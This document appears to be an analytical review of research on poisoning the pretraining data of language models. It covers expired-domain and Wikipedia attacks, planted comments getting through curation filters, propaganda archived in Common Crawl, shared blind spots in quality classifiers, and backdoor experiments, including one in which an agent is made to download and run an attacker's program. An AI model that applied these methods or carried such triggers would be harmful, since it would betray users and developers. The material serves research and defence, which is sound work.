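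The attack reaches only developers who use the poisoned snapshot. If volunteers have reversed the edit, the next month's snapshot is clean. Some developers may not use snapshots and instead have bots read the live articles. In a 2025 presentation, Wikimedia attributed 35% of its page views, and 65% of its most expensive traffic, to bots. An AI company's bot that reads the article at another time will probably miss an edit that lasted an hour. Wikimedia's move to monthly snapshots halves the number of opportunities for an attack but probably leaves more developers sharing each snapshot.

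Replacing the images on an expired domain affects only people who download them afterward without checking their hashes. Because each download is a separate request, the poisoner's server can also send different images to different people. One expired domain can still affect more than one dataset, because maintainers build smaller image lists from larger ones. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, comes almost entirely from LAION-2B-en, so the same domain may appear in both.

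Split-view poisoning in the strict sense hardly applies to the main text collections used to train language models, because their maintainers distribute the text itself. *Anti-AI in the Wild* describes a search for pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated nonsense. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from one such maze in 2025. Two of its crawls held 36 of these pages, and the researchers found one of them in the parts of FineWeb that came from those crawls. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's to the second, so everyone who trains on that part of FineWeb gets the text collected in a single visit to the page.

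Expired domains could therefore still matter for text. A poisoner could buy one and publish false articles there before Common Crawl's next visit. If the crawler captured them, every developer who used that crawl would have the same copy, as with a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot. Hashes would not expose the false text, because it would be the original. The poisoner would not need to predict the time of the visit, since the articles could stay up for months. Success is less certain than with an image dataset, where the address is already listed, because a new article, or a comment left on somebody else's page, still has to get through the crawl and the filters.

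## How much planted text reaches a training corpus

Most text that an outsider plants on the web never reaches a finished training corpus. In 2026, two teams measured how much gets through. Graf and colleagues simulated comments on other people's websites and ran them through one developer's filters. DFRLab counted how much real propaganda Common Crawl had archived and tested whether a large model could recite it.

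### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It estimates the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text an outsider tries to plant on a web page ends up in a finished training corpus. This is the product of three chances:

1. The page lets outsiders add text.
2. The added text survives text extraction.
3. The extracted page passes the filters.

The researchers took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release, found comments on 3.4% of them, and treated every page with comments as open to a poisoner. They worked on saved copies of the pages, without posting anything on real websites, and replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging about 37 words. They then applied the extraction tool and filters used for Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3. They also posted comments on test sites on their own computers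 to check that a new comment would show up in a crawl.

For every 100,000 crawled pages, their rates work out as follows:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the extracted pages, so the inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

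That figure is a share of all crawled pages, most of which have no comments, so it applies to a poisoner who tries pages at random. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the corpus is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for a backdoor. At 0.13%, getting that many into a corpus would take about 186,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. But 97% of those attempts would be on pages without comments, and a poisoner who skipped these pages would need only about 6,300.

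A comment's wording seems to have little effect on whether its page passes the filters. Pages with planted comments passed almost as often as pages with their original comments (5.5% against 7.2%), and repeatedly rewriting the planted comments with an AI model's help did not significantly raise the pass rate. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and other people wrote most of the text on each page.

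### The comparison with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. Ettinger and colleagues count 6.67 million Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents among the 9.97 billion in their pool, which had already been through most of the filtering, whereas the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before any filtering. Rule and language filters kept only about 15% of the crawled documents for Olmo 3, so 0.13% of the crawl would be nearly 1% of what was left. Removing duplicates would change this again, by an unknown amount. A fairer comparison would therefore probably make comments look more important.

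However, the comparison assumes that somebody posts on every page with comments in the archive. It also counts documents, not words. The average Wikipedia document in the pool has about 550 tokens, roughly ten times as many as a planted comment.

Comments could, however, be planted later. The Wikipedia text in Dolma 3 dates from March 2023, so later edits could not have reached Olmo 3 through it, while the crawled pages run to the end of 2024.

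### How far to trust the estimate

The 3.4% is the least certain of the three numbers. A page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, took posts without an account. Applying that share would cut the inclusion probability to about 0.03%. This reduction may be too large, since a poisoner can open accounts. But even forms that require no account may have moderators or spam filters that can't be detected from a saved page. The two counts are also hard to reconcile, because the second used half as many archive files but found about sixty times as many pages with comments. The 3.4% could therefore be either too low or too high.

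The estimate also doesn't account for the chance that the crawler misses a comment, because every page in the sample was already in the crawl. In a real campaign, a comment reaches the archive only if the crawler revisits the page while the comment is up, which lowers the campaign's chances of success.

Graf and colleagues tested only one curation pipeline, and results vary widely between pipelines. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports a test with text from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty material to AI crawlers. The filters behind DCLM kept 0.1% of the text, those behind FineWeb kept 13.0%, and those behind C4, a collection that Google built in 2019, kept 50.8%. The test used whole documents rather than comments, so these rates do not carry over to HalfLife.

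The same study also compared its simulation with a real corpus, which is rarely done. Its copy of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived pages from the Nepenthes maze, and the researchers found one page out of 36 in FineWeb itself. The two results are consistent, but one page is too few to confirm the rate.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on poisoned pages that had passed the filters. The claim that one company was better than its rival survived in 65.3% of the documents, but a backdoor trigger survived in only 6.7%, because the trigger is a meaningless string of letters that looks like an error to be cleaned up. Rewriting therefore protects much better against hidden triggers than against false claims, as long as the developer does not also train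 on the original pages.

### Why advertisements failed

Graf and colleagues found that text placed through online advertising does not reach Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay a network to put it on thousands of sites whose owners never review it. They examined about 1.06 million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the page's scripts fetch the advertisement only when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts.

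A crawler that runs scripts collects little more advertising text than one that doesn't. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser, most of the ad slots filled, but 76% of them held an embedded page whose contents the browser keeps separate from the main page. About 6% contained readable text, but it consisted of Google's suggested topics and stray code, and none came from an advertiser.

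These results cover only advertisements that networks place automatically. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, which are part of the page's own text and should pass through a crawl like any other article.

### Propaganda in Common Crawl

A publisher that plants text on its own websites still needs a crawler to save the pages. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the Pravda network's English-language site and found 37 articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site is easy to crawl. Its robots.txt file links to a sitemap, which lists its pages, and the crawler uses any sitemap it finds there, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Common Crawl also gives priority to addresses that are well connected by links. DFRLab suspects that the site had become more valuable to the crawler by late 2024.

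Forty thousand pages is still a small number. Common Crawl keeps only a sample of each site, and the English-language site had 2.4 million articles by late October 2026, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), published by CheckFirst, which tracks the network. A single crawl holds about 50,000 pages for every archived Pravda page. DFRLab calls the number of Pravda pages "paltry" compared with the whole archive but still expects them to skew models' answers.

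The number of pages alone cannot support that prediction, because nobody knows how many survive filtering. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested three text pipelines, which kept between 0.2% and 15.3% of ordinary crawled pages. At those rates, between 80 and about 6,000 of the Pravda pages would remain. The true number could be higher, because the Pravda pages are in English and these pipelines discard pages in other languages. It could also be lower, because the network republishes other outlets' material and developers remove duplicates. A developer who knows about the network can also block its domains, but comments scattered across thousands of legitimate sites are much harder to block.

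### Testing whether a model can recite it

To find out whether archived propaganda gets into a model, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had no post-training. The testers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. The model's training text ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so they tested older material:

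| Material | In Common Crawl | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with false claims about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost the whole article, nearly word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without the article text | Nothing |
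| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Readable text | Almost the whole release, nearly word for word |

The Glassbridge articles failed, as the advertisements did, because scripts load the text after the page opens. Press releases on the network's sites are in the raw code, so Common Crawl captures them. Paid text can evidently reach a model when it appears as ordinary page text.

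Reciting a whole article is good evidence that a model trained on its text, but weaker evidence of where the text came from. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized passages from a model's training data. A model trained on the remaining data could still complete a substantial fraction of the passages. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) attributes similar results in other studies to near-copies left in the data, and argues that any claim of memorization needs a matched comparison to rule out false positives. DFRLab does not report such a comparison, though the model's failure with "Reliable Russian News" shows that it does not complete every propaganda article it is given.

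DFRLab's illustration of the CGTN release comes from PR Newswire, a service that distributes press releases, so the model may have learned the release from sites with no connection to Glassbridge. DFRLab thinks the 17 captures probably explain why the model knew the RT article. But Meta removes duplicates before training, so copies on other websites, with slightly different text around them, may have mattered more.

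A model's failure to recite a text is even weaker evidence about what its training data contained. *Apertus* (2025) reports that two models could not recite book passages that their developers had put into the training text up to 128 times, because the training method was designed to prevent memorization. Meta may also have filtered out "Reliable Russian News", since *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's own text extractor and quality filters that rely on language models. This test is not enough to support DFRLab's heading that Doppelgänger "has made little progress in compromising LLMs".

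### Is training data "already compromised"?

DFRLab's headline conclusion is that training data for language models "has already been compromised". This is true in the limited sense that a public archive contains state propaganda and at least one large model memorized some of it nearly word for word. But RT published its article openly, for human readers, and a crawler saved it in the usual way. Nothing in the test suggests that anyone placed the article in the archive to change a model.

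The claim is much weaker if it means that the Pravda network's campaign has worked. DFRLab itself cautions that archived pages may never enter training data, that Meta filters its data, and that nobody can precisely reconstruct what a model learned from. The model DFRLab tested also predates nearly all of the network's articles. And a model that can continue an RT article from its first sentence may not repeat the article's claims when asked about the laboratories.

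Researchers could check more directly by searching FineWeb for the Pravda site's addresses, much as they did for the Nepenthes pages. FineWeb is public and covers crawls up to June 2025. Olmo 3's training data is public too, but its web text ends in December 2024, when Common Crawl had only just begun to save Pravda pages in large numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic were still collecting pages in 2026 and could have collected many more of these articles, but outsiders cannot search their training data.

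## Filtering tools that developers share

The gardening page has to pass through a curation pipeline before a model can train on it. Many developers build their pipelines from the same free software, and others start from a collection that someone else has already filtered. Developers therefore share filtering tools and filtered collections as well as the crawled pages. A planted page that passes one of these filters will pass it again for any developer who uses the same settings.

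### From crawled page to training text

Ettinger and colleagues prepared the web pages in Dolma 3 in five steps:

1. A program called Resiliparse extracts the readable text from each page's code.
2. Rules remove pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites. They also remove pages that are very short or very long, contain too many symbols or too few letters, repeat themselves a great deal, or contain common spam phrases.
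3. A small program identifies each page's language and discards everything except English.
4. Three passes remove duplicates: first exact copies, then near-copies, then repeated passages of 500 bytes or more.
5. One classifier assigns each page to one of 24 topics and another scores its quality. The team then divides each topic into 20 quality bands.

When several pages are nearly identical, Dolma 3 keeps the one crawled most recently. If somebody adds a comment to an old page, the capture with the comment may therefore replace the earlier, clean one.

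The fifth step also determines how often a page appears in the training text. Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-scoring pages and used the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% and use the top 5% seven times. Removing duplicates hinders a poisoner who posts the same text on many sites, but a single planted page with a very high score could still appear seven times.

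The quality cutoff differs between topics because the team first decided how much of each topic to include, and gave science and software a much larger share than they have on the web. Some cutoffs are very low. In one simulation, Graf and colleagues planted a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page containing it scored 0.003 for quality, but the cutoff for its topic, education and jobs, was about 0.00001, so it passed.

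### What the pipelines take from one another

Much of this design comes from DCLM. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, chose Resiliparse for that collection because it gave results similar to those of a rival program, Trafilatura, and ran eight times faster. The Olmo team used the same program. For crawls that DCLM already covered, they took over DCLM's extracted text where they could. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built FineWeb in the same period with somewhat different parts:

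| Step | DCLM | FineWeb | Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Resiliparse | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
| Rules | Those of RefinedWeb | Those of MassiveText, most of C4's, three new ones | Close to DCLM's |
| Duplicates | Removed with a Bloom filter, a fast approximate method | Near-copies removed within each crawl | Copies, near-copies and repeated passages removed across crawls |
| Quality classifier | Favors clear answers and explanations | None, except in the stricter FineWeb-Edu | Favors answers, explanations and chat |

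Because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, a page that stays online for a year can enter the collection several times.

The filtering rules trace back to MassiveText, the collection DeepMind used to train its Gopher model in 2021. FineWeb applies MassiveText's rules with their original thresholds. DCLM's rules come from RefinedWeb, whose makers drew on MassiveText, and Dolma 3's rules come from DCLM. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes Gopher's rules as standard in modern pipelines.

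Other developers reuse whole collections. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes how IBM made its own collection by applying further classifiers to all 96 crawls in FineWeb. The Turkish model in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) was trained partly on the Turkish portion of FineWeb2, FineWeb's multilingual successor. For more recent pages, its developers used Trafilatura, rules in the style of Gopher and C4, and FineWeb's settings for finding near-copies. The Olmo team used the same settings for academic PDFs.

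Many developers share filtering tools, but not all do. The developers of a family of Polish models wrote their own cleaning software and trained a quality classifier on documents that people had labeled, according to *PLLuM* (2025).

Filtering may also begin to influence what crawlers collect. Common Crawl already publishes labels showing which pages in its archive passed GneissWeb's filter. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), written by an employee of the Common Crawl Foundation, proposes sampling about three pages from each site and crawling more deeply where the sample scores well. In simulations on pages already collected, this method found up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per page fetched as crawling every site to the same depth. If Common Crawl adopted the idea, one classifier's scores would affect every developer who uses the archive, including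 those with different filters. A site with polished but false articles could then have more of its pages archived.

### What the quality classifiers select

A quality classifier's scores depend on the examples of good text its makers trained it on. Li and colleagues trained DCLM's classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were ordinary crawled pages, and half were good examples from two sources: OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers for training assistants, and popular posts in Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. DCLM keeps only the highest-scoring 10% of pages. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same two kinds of good examples plus two collections of chatbot conversations.

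FineWeb-Edu selects for educational value instead. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, telling it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They then trained a smaller model to imitate those scores and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher. This reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

Both teams kept these classifiers because small models trained on the selected pages did better on standard tests. Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality helped little in choosing training data. None of the classifiers checks facts, so a clear, friendly page wrongly explaining that slug poison is harmless to dogs could score well on all of them.

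The two best-known classifiers, DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's, choose mostly different pages. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran both on the same crawl while building a dataset for NVIDIA. Both classifiers gave a high rating to only 10.1% of the pages that at least one of them rated highly. DCLM's classifier selected about 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's selected, roughly twice what chance would produce, given that DCLM's selected 11% of the text in a related test.

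Ostendorff compared twelve classifiers on 462,494 pages. Most of the general-quality classifiers partly agreed with each other, but DCLM's scores were largely unrelated to the others' and negatively correlated (-0.46) with those of one NVIDIA classifier. Language explains some of this disagreement. The sample included pages in many languages, and DCLM's classifier, which was trained on English examples, scored non-English sites much higher than English ones. DCLM and Dolma 3 select for English, so much of the disagreement would not arise in their data. Su and colleagues' comparison is therefore the better guide for English text.

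This disagreement between filters mainly protects models against a poisoner who has only a few pages. Suppose somebody plants 1,000 different pages with the same message, and the filters treat them as they treated ordinary text in Su and colleagues' tests. FineWeb-Edu's classifier would select about 80 of them and DCLM's about 110, with fewer than 20 in common. Models trained on the two selections would learn the same message from mostly different pages. Strict filters reject more of the pages, so the poisoner has to plant more.

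Combining classifiers can make it easier for a poisoner to get a page through. To get more usable text for NVIDIA's collection, Su and colleagues scored each page with DCLM's classifier and two of their own, then used the highest of the three scores. This classed 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each classifier alone, but it means that a planted page has to score well on only one classifier. The team also stopped applying the rule-based filters to high-quality text, so a planted page that scored well would avoid those filters too.

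### Shared blind spots and shared repairs

The best evidence that several filters share a blind spot concerns writing style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information in them. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and NVIDIA's two classifiers. All three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. At the usual cutoff of 3, the classifiers would have rejected the original but accepted the rewritten version for roughly 5% to 7% of the pages.

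Some of the rewritten pages may have deserved better scores, since clearer prose can be more educational. To check this, the researchers had people score 100 pages using the same criteria as a Llama model. The people's scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's, which suggests that the classifiers learned some of their leniency from the language models that graded their training examples. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers picked pages whose scores had changed the most.

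All three classifiers are built on the same small language model, and Su and colleagues trained NVIDIA's two on the same 460,000 pages that Penedo and colleagues had used. The shared weakness is therefore not surprising, and it may not extend to DCLM's classifier, which the study did not test. Still, this is how common-mode flaws arise, since NVIDIA's classifiers had the same weakness even though NVIDIA used different models to grade the pages.

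A poisoner can download these filters and test a text before publishing it. Graf and colleagues gained little by doing this with comments, but a site's owner writes the whole page and has more to gain. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could exploit the weakness in this way, though they did not test deliberately poisoned text.

Shared tools can also spread improvements. If the maintainers of a widely used blocklist added the Pravda network's domains, every pipeline that downloads the list would exclude those sites the next time it ran. If a programmer changed Resiliparse to recognize and drop comments, the kind of change Graf and colleagues suggest, both DCLM and Dolma 3 could benefit.

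A repair to a shared tool reaches only developers who run the pipeline again. Improving Resiliparse would not change the text that the Olmo team took from DCLM, because the DCLM team had already extracted it. A correction to FineWeb would not reach IBM's collection until IBM rebuilt it from the corrected version. Developers who reuse a collection copy any planted text along with everything else, and somebody has to decide to remove it from each copy.

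### What happens when a model rewrites the pages

Graf and colleagues tested rewriting by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia, in passages of up to 225 words. About two thirds of the planted claims about companies survived, but almost none of the artificial-looking poison did. Gibberish meant to make a model answer with nonsense survived in 1.2% of the pages. Text that repeated the preceding instructions, meant to make a model reveal instructions it had received, survived in 1.0%.

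The researchers also planted harmful answers paired with a trigger. The trigger rarely survived rewriting, but the harmful answers did in 70% of the pages. A model given the rewritten pages would therefore be trained mostly on harmful answers without the trigger meant to hide them. Any harmful behavior it learned would probably be easier to discover, because it would not depend on a secret phrase.

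Rewriting might even make false claims look more reliable. Su and colleagues used the same kind of Wikipedia-style paraphrase on NVIDIA's low-quality pages, turning 403 billion tokens into 336 billion tokens of cleaner prose. They did not check whether the new text was accurate or faithful to the original. If the gardening page had been too badly written to score well, this step could have given it the tone of an encyclopedia while keeping the claim about dogs. However, they used a different language model from Graf and colleagues, so false claims may survive at a different rate.

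NVIDIA put its better pages through further kinds of rewriting. In one, the model wrote questions and answers about the facts in a page. Given the gardening page, it might well write a question about whether the slug poison is safe for dogs, much as a worried owner would ask a chatbot, and answer that it is. Nobody seems to have tested whether planted text survives this rewriting. If it does, it could reach models other than NVIDIA's, because Ettinger and colleagues used 5 billion tokens of these questions and answers in Olmo 3's midtraining.

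### Filters that companies keep private

It is much harder to tell how closely the filters behind the most popular chatbots resemble the open ones. Penedo and colleagues reported in 2024 that Meta and Microsoft had filtered the unpublished training data for Llama 3 and Phi-3 with the same general technique used for FineWeb-Edu, which relies on a classifier trained on a language model's judgments of educational value. The companies may have used different classifiers or cutoffs, and both models are now old.

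Different companies' filters are likely to be somewhat similar, because companies can read the open research, copy whatever works, and judge their filters by many of the same tests. If they also use language models to grade their examples, their classifiers may overrate an encyclopedic style too. But companies with similar goals can still build different filters. Li, Penedo and their colleagues all used test results to develop theirs, and the two classifiers selected mostly different pages.

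A company may also test the open tools and reject them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that tried the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, found that their scores agreed only weakly with human judgments, and trained its own. In its tests on English web text, a model needed about 1.35 times as much computing power to reach the same performance with DCLM's classifier as with the new one. A difference of that size gives large companies a strong reason to build their own filters. If those filters are kept private, poisoners cannot test against them in advance, but outside researchers also cannot check them for shared blind spots.

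## Hidden triggers planted in pretraining data

A planted page that passes the filters joins billions of others in the training text and may have no noticeable effect. Researchers mostly use backdoors to find out when such text does change a model. For example, a poisoner might plant documents in which nonsense always follows a made-up word, the trigger. A model that learns the pattern will write nonsense whenever the trigger appears in a user's question or in a web page it is reading. It behaves normally on other inputs, so a developer's ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

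Judging a backdoor takes at least two measurements. The first is the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behavior. The second is how often the model behaves normally without the trigger. Some teams also test strings that resemble the trigger, because a backdoor that responds to them is easier to discover. If the planted behavior is to output gibberish, they measure the output's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability.

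To study poison in pretraining properly, a team has to train a model from scratch for every condition it compares. This is expensive, so the models in these experiments are much smaller than commercial models. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of weights, also called parameters.

### Four attacks at a 0.1% poison rate

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to follow poison from pretraining through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, using clean data. They tested four attacks, each in its own set of models:

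| Planted behavior | Trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the text it was given, which may be confidential | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or one false fact, over the alternative | No | Consistent bias toward the planted answer |

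The third attack failed, but its trigger often made the models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn anything as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful request. If so, the failure is weak evidence about whether safety training would protect a more capable model.

The team also tried the gibberish attack at lower rates, down to 0.0001%, and it clearly worked at 0.001% and above. In a training set of this size, 0.001% is about a million tokens. *Train Once, Answer All* reports an independent replication of the gibberish and text-repeating attacks in a model trained on 210 billion tokens, 235 million of which the researchers had replaced with poisoned ones. The text-repeating attack worked even in a model with 179 million parameters.

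Zhang and colleagues thought a 0.1% poisoning rate was practical because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they sampled from, so a poisoner who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia would control about 0.27% of the whole dataset. This argument is weaker now. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's training text, and the same calculation gives about 0.0026%. That is still above the lowest rate at which the gibberish attack worked, but the calculation doesn't account for Wikipedia's defenses against mass edits.

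All the models in the study trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether a poisoner needs to control a certain share of the training text or a certain number of tokens. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 100 million poisoned tokens, but one million might still be enough if the number matters rather than the share.

### The number of documents against their share

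To separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data, Souly and colleagues gave larger models more text but the same number of poisoned documents. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each version, for a total of 72 models.

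The planted behavior was again to output gibberish after a trigger. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50, the point at which the text becomes noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with perplexity increases above 200 by the end of training.

The share of poison in the largest model's training text follows from the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens:

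- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion training tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

In the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens. The poison was more than 20 times as diluted in the largest model, yet the backdoor was about as strong. The result also roughly agrees with the earlier study in token counts. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000, while Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect at a million but not at 100,000.

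A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers released copies from many points in its training. Here the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The team took copies that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text and trained each one further on fully poisoned batches. All three learned the backdoor after about four of these batches, so the amount of earlier clean training made little difference.

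The pattern also held in fine-tuning. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, and it can even help the poisoner. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned fine-tuning examples could fail on its own but produce a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. With the clean examples for comparison, the model learned that the trigger distinguished the poisoned ones.

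For some kinds of harm, the poisoned share of the training data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that random poison worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text more as that share grows. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs more poison for a larger dataset, but one who wants to plant a hidden trigger may not.

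The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model's weights. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, lowering the learning rate raised the number from 20 to 90. Developers choose their own learning rates, so a set of documents just large enough to poison one company's model could be too small for another's. A poisoner who plants several times the minimum would probably avoid this problem.

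The results from the 72 models are more limited than a reader might assume from the headline number. The planted behavior was producing gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger, and the team measured it in models that had not gone through post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors.

Related tests showed that such backdoors can fade. When the team trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had spread the poison through training, even though all the versions had started near 100%. In another test, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 English answers to German questions as a stand-in for safety training, and the success rate dropped almost to zero. But this trained the model to do the reverse of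 the planted behavior. A developer who does not know what was planted could do this only by luck, or because safety training already targets that behavior.

### A response that never appears in the training text

The poisoned documents in these two studies contain the trigger and the behavior side by side, so anyone who knew the trigger could search for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn to associate a secret prompt with a secret response even when the response appears nowhere in the training text. The method was meant to help dataset owners find out whether somebody had trained a model on their data.

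The team calculated how training on the secret pair would push the weights of a model they had already trained. A program then searched for other token sequences that would push the weights in nearly the same direction. The team scattered these sequences through the training text of new models, which had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The sequences made up less than 0.005% of the tokens in that text.

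This result is weaker than the gibberish backdoor because the team only checked whether each correct token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely choices, without requiring the model to give the response. A token would pass this test by chance about once in 2,500 tries. The largest model had so many matches that the probability of a coincidence was below 1 in 10<sup>55</sup>. This is overwhelming evidence that a model trained on the data, but it does not show that a poisoner could use the method to control what a model does.

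The method also has practical drawbacks for a poisoner. The optimized sequences look like strings of random words, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated them all low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues also assumed that the poisoner knows the developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Poison made with a model of one size worked on models of other sizes, but all of these models shared a tokenizer. Companies often use different tokenizers, so the technique currently seems poorly suited to planting the same flaw in several companies' models. The team did not test whether the secret survives post-training.

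### A backdoor that makes an agent run a program

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that could do more damage than gibberish or secret responses, which are only text. They built agents that carry out a user's requests by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled. The attacker could replace that program at any time, and so could cause harm they hadn't planned when they planted the text.

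The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then trained the models further on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. They compared a rare kind of trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a string that does not occur in normal text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in a request from someone who works there.

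They gave the agents about 1,000 prompts for each trigger and ran every prompt 32 times. Their main measure counts a prompt as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in those 32 tries. They argue that this is appropriate because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The chance on a single try is much lower:

| Trigger | Parameters | At least once in 32 tries (range of three runs) | On a single try |
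|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

For the rare trigger, the successes must have clustered on certain prompts. If every try in the 4-billion-parameter model had had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of the prompts would have produced the command at least once, more than actually did. Repeating a request therefore helps the attacker less than it would if the tries were independent.

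These figures come from poison written as ordinary prose. A second style, which imitated conversations with an agent, was less effective. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare one. Zhang and colleagues also used imitation conversations, so their study may have underestimated what a poisoner could achieve.

The backdoor was specific to its trigger. Models trained without poison never issued the command, and after post-training the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger. The poisoned models also did about as well as the clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

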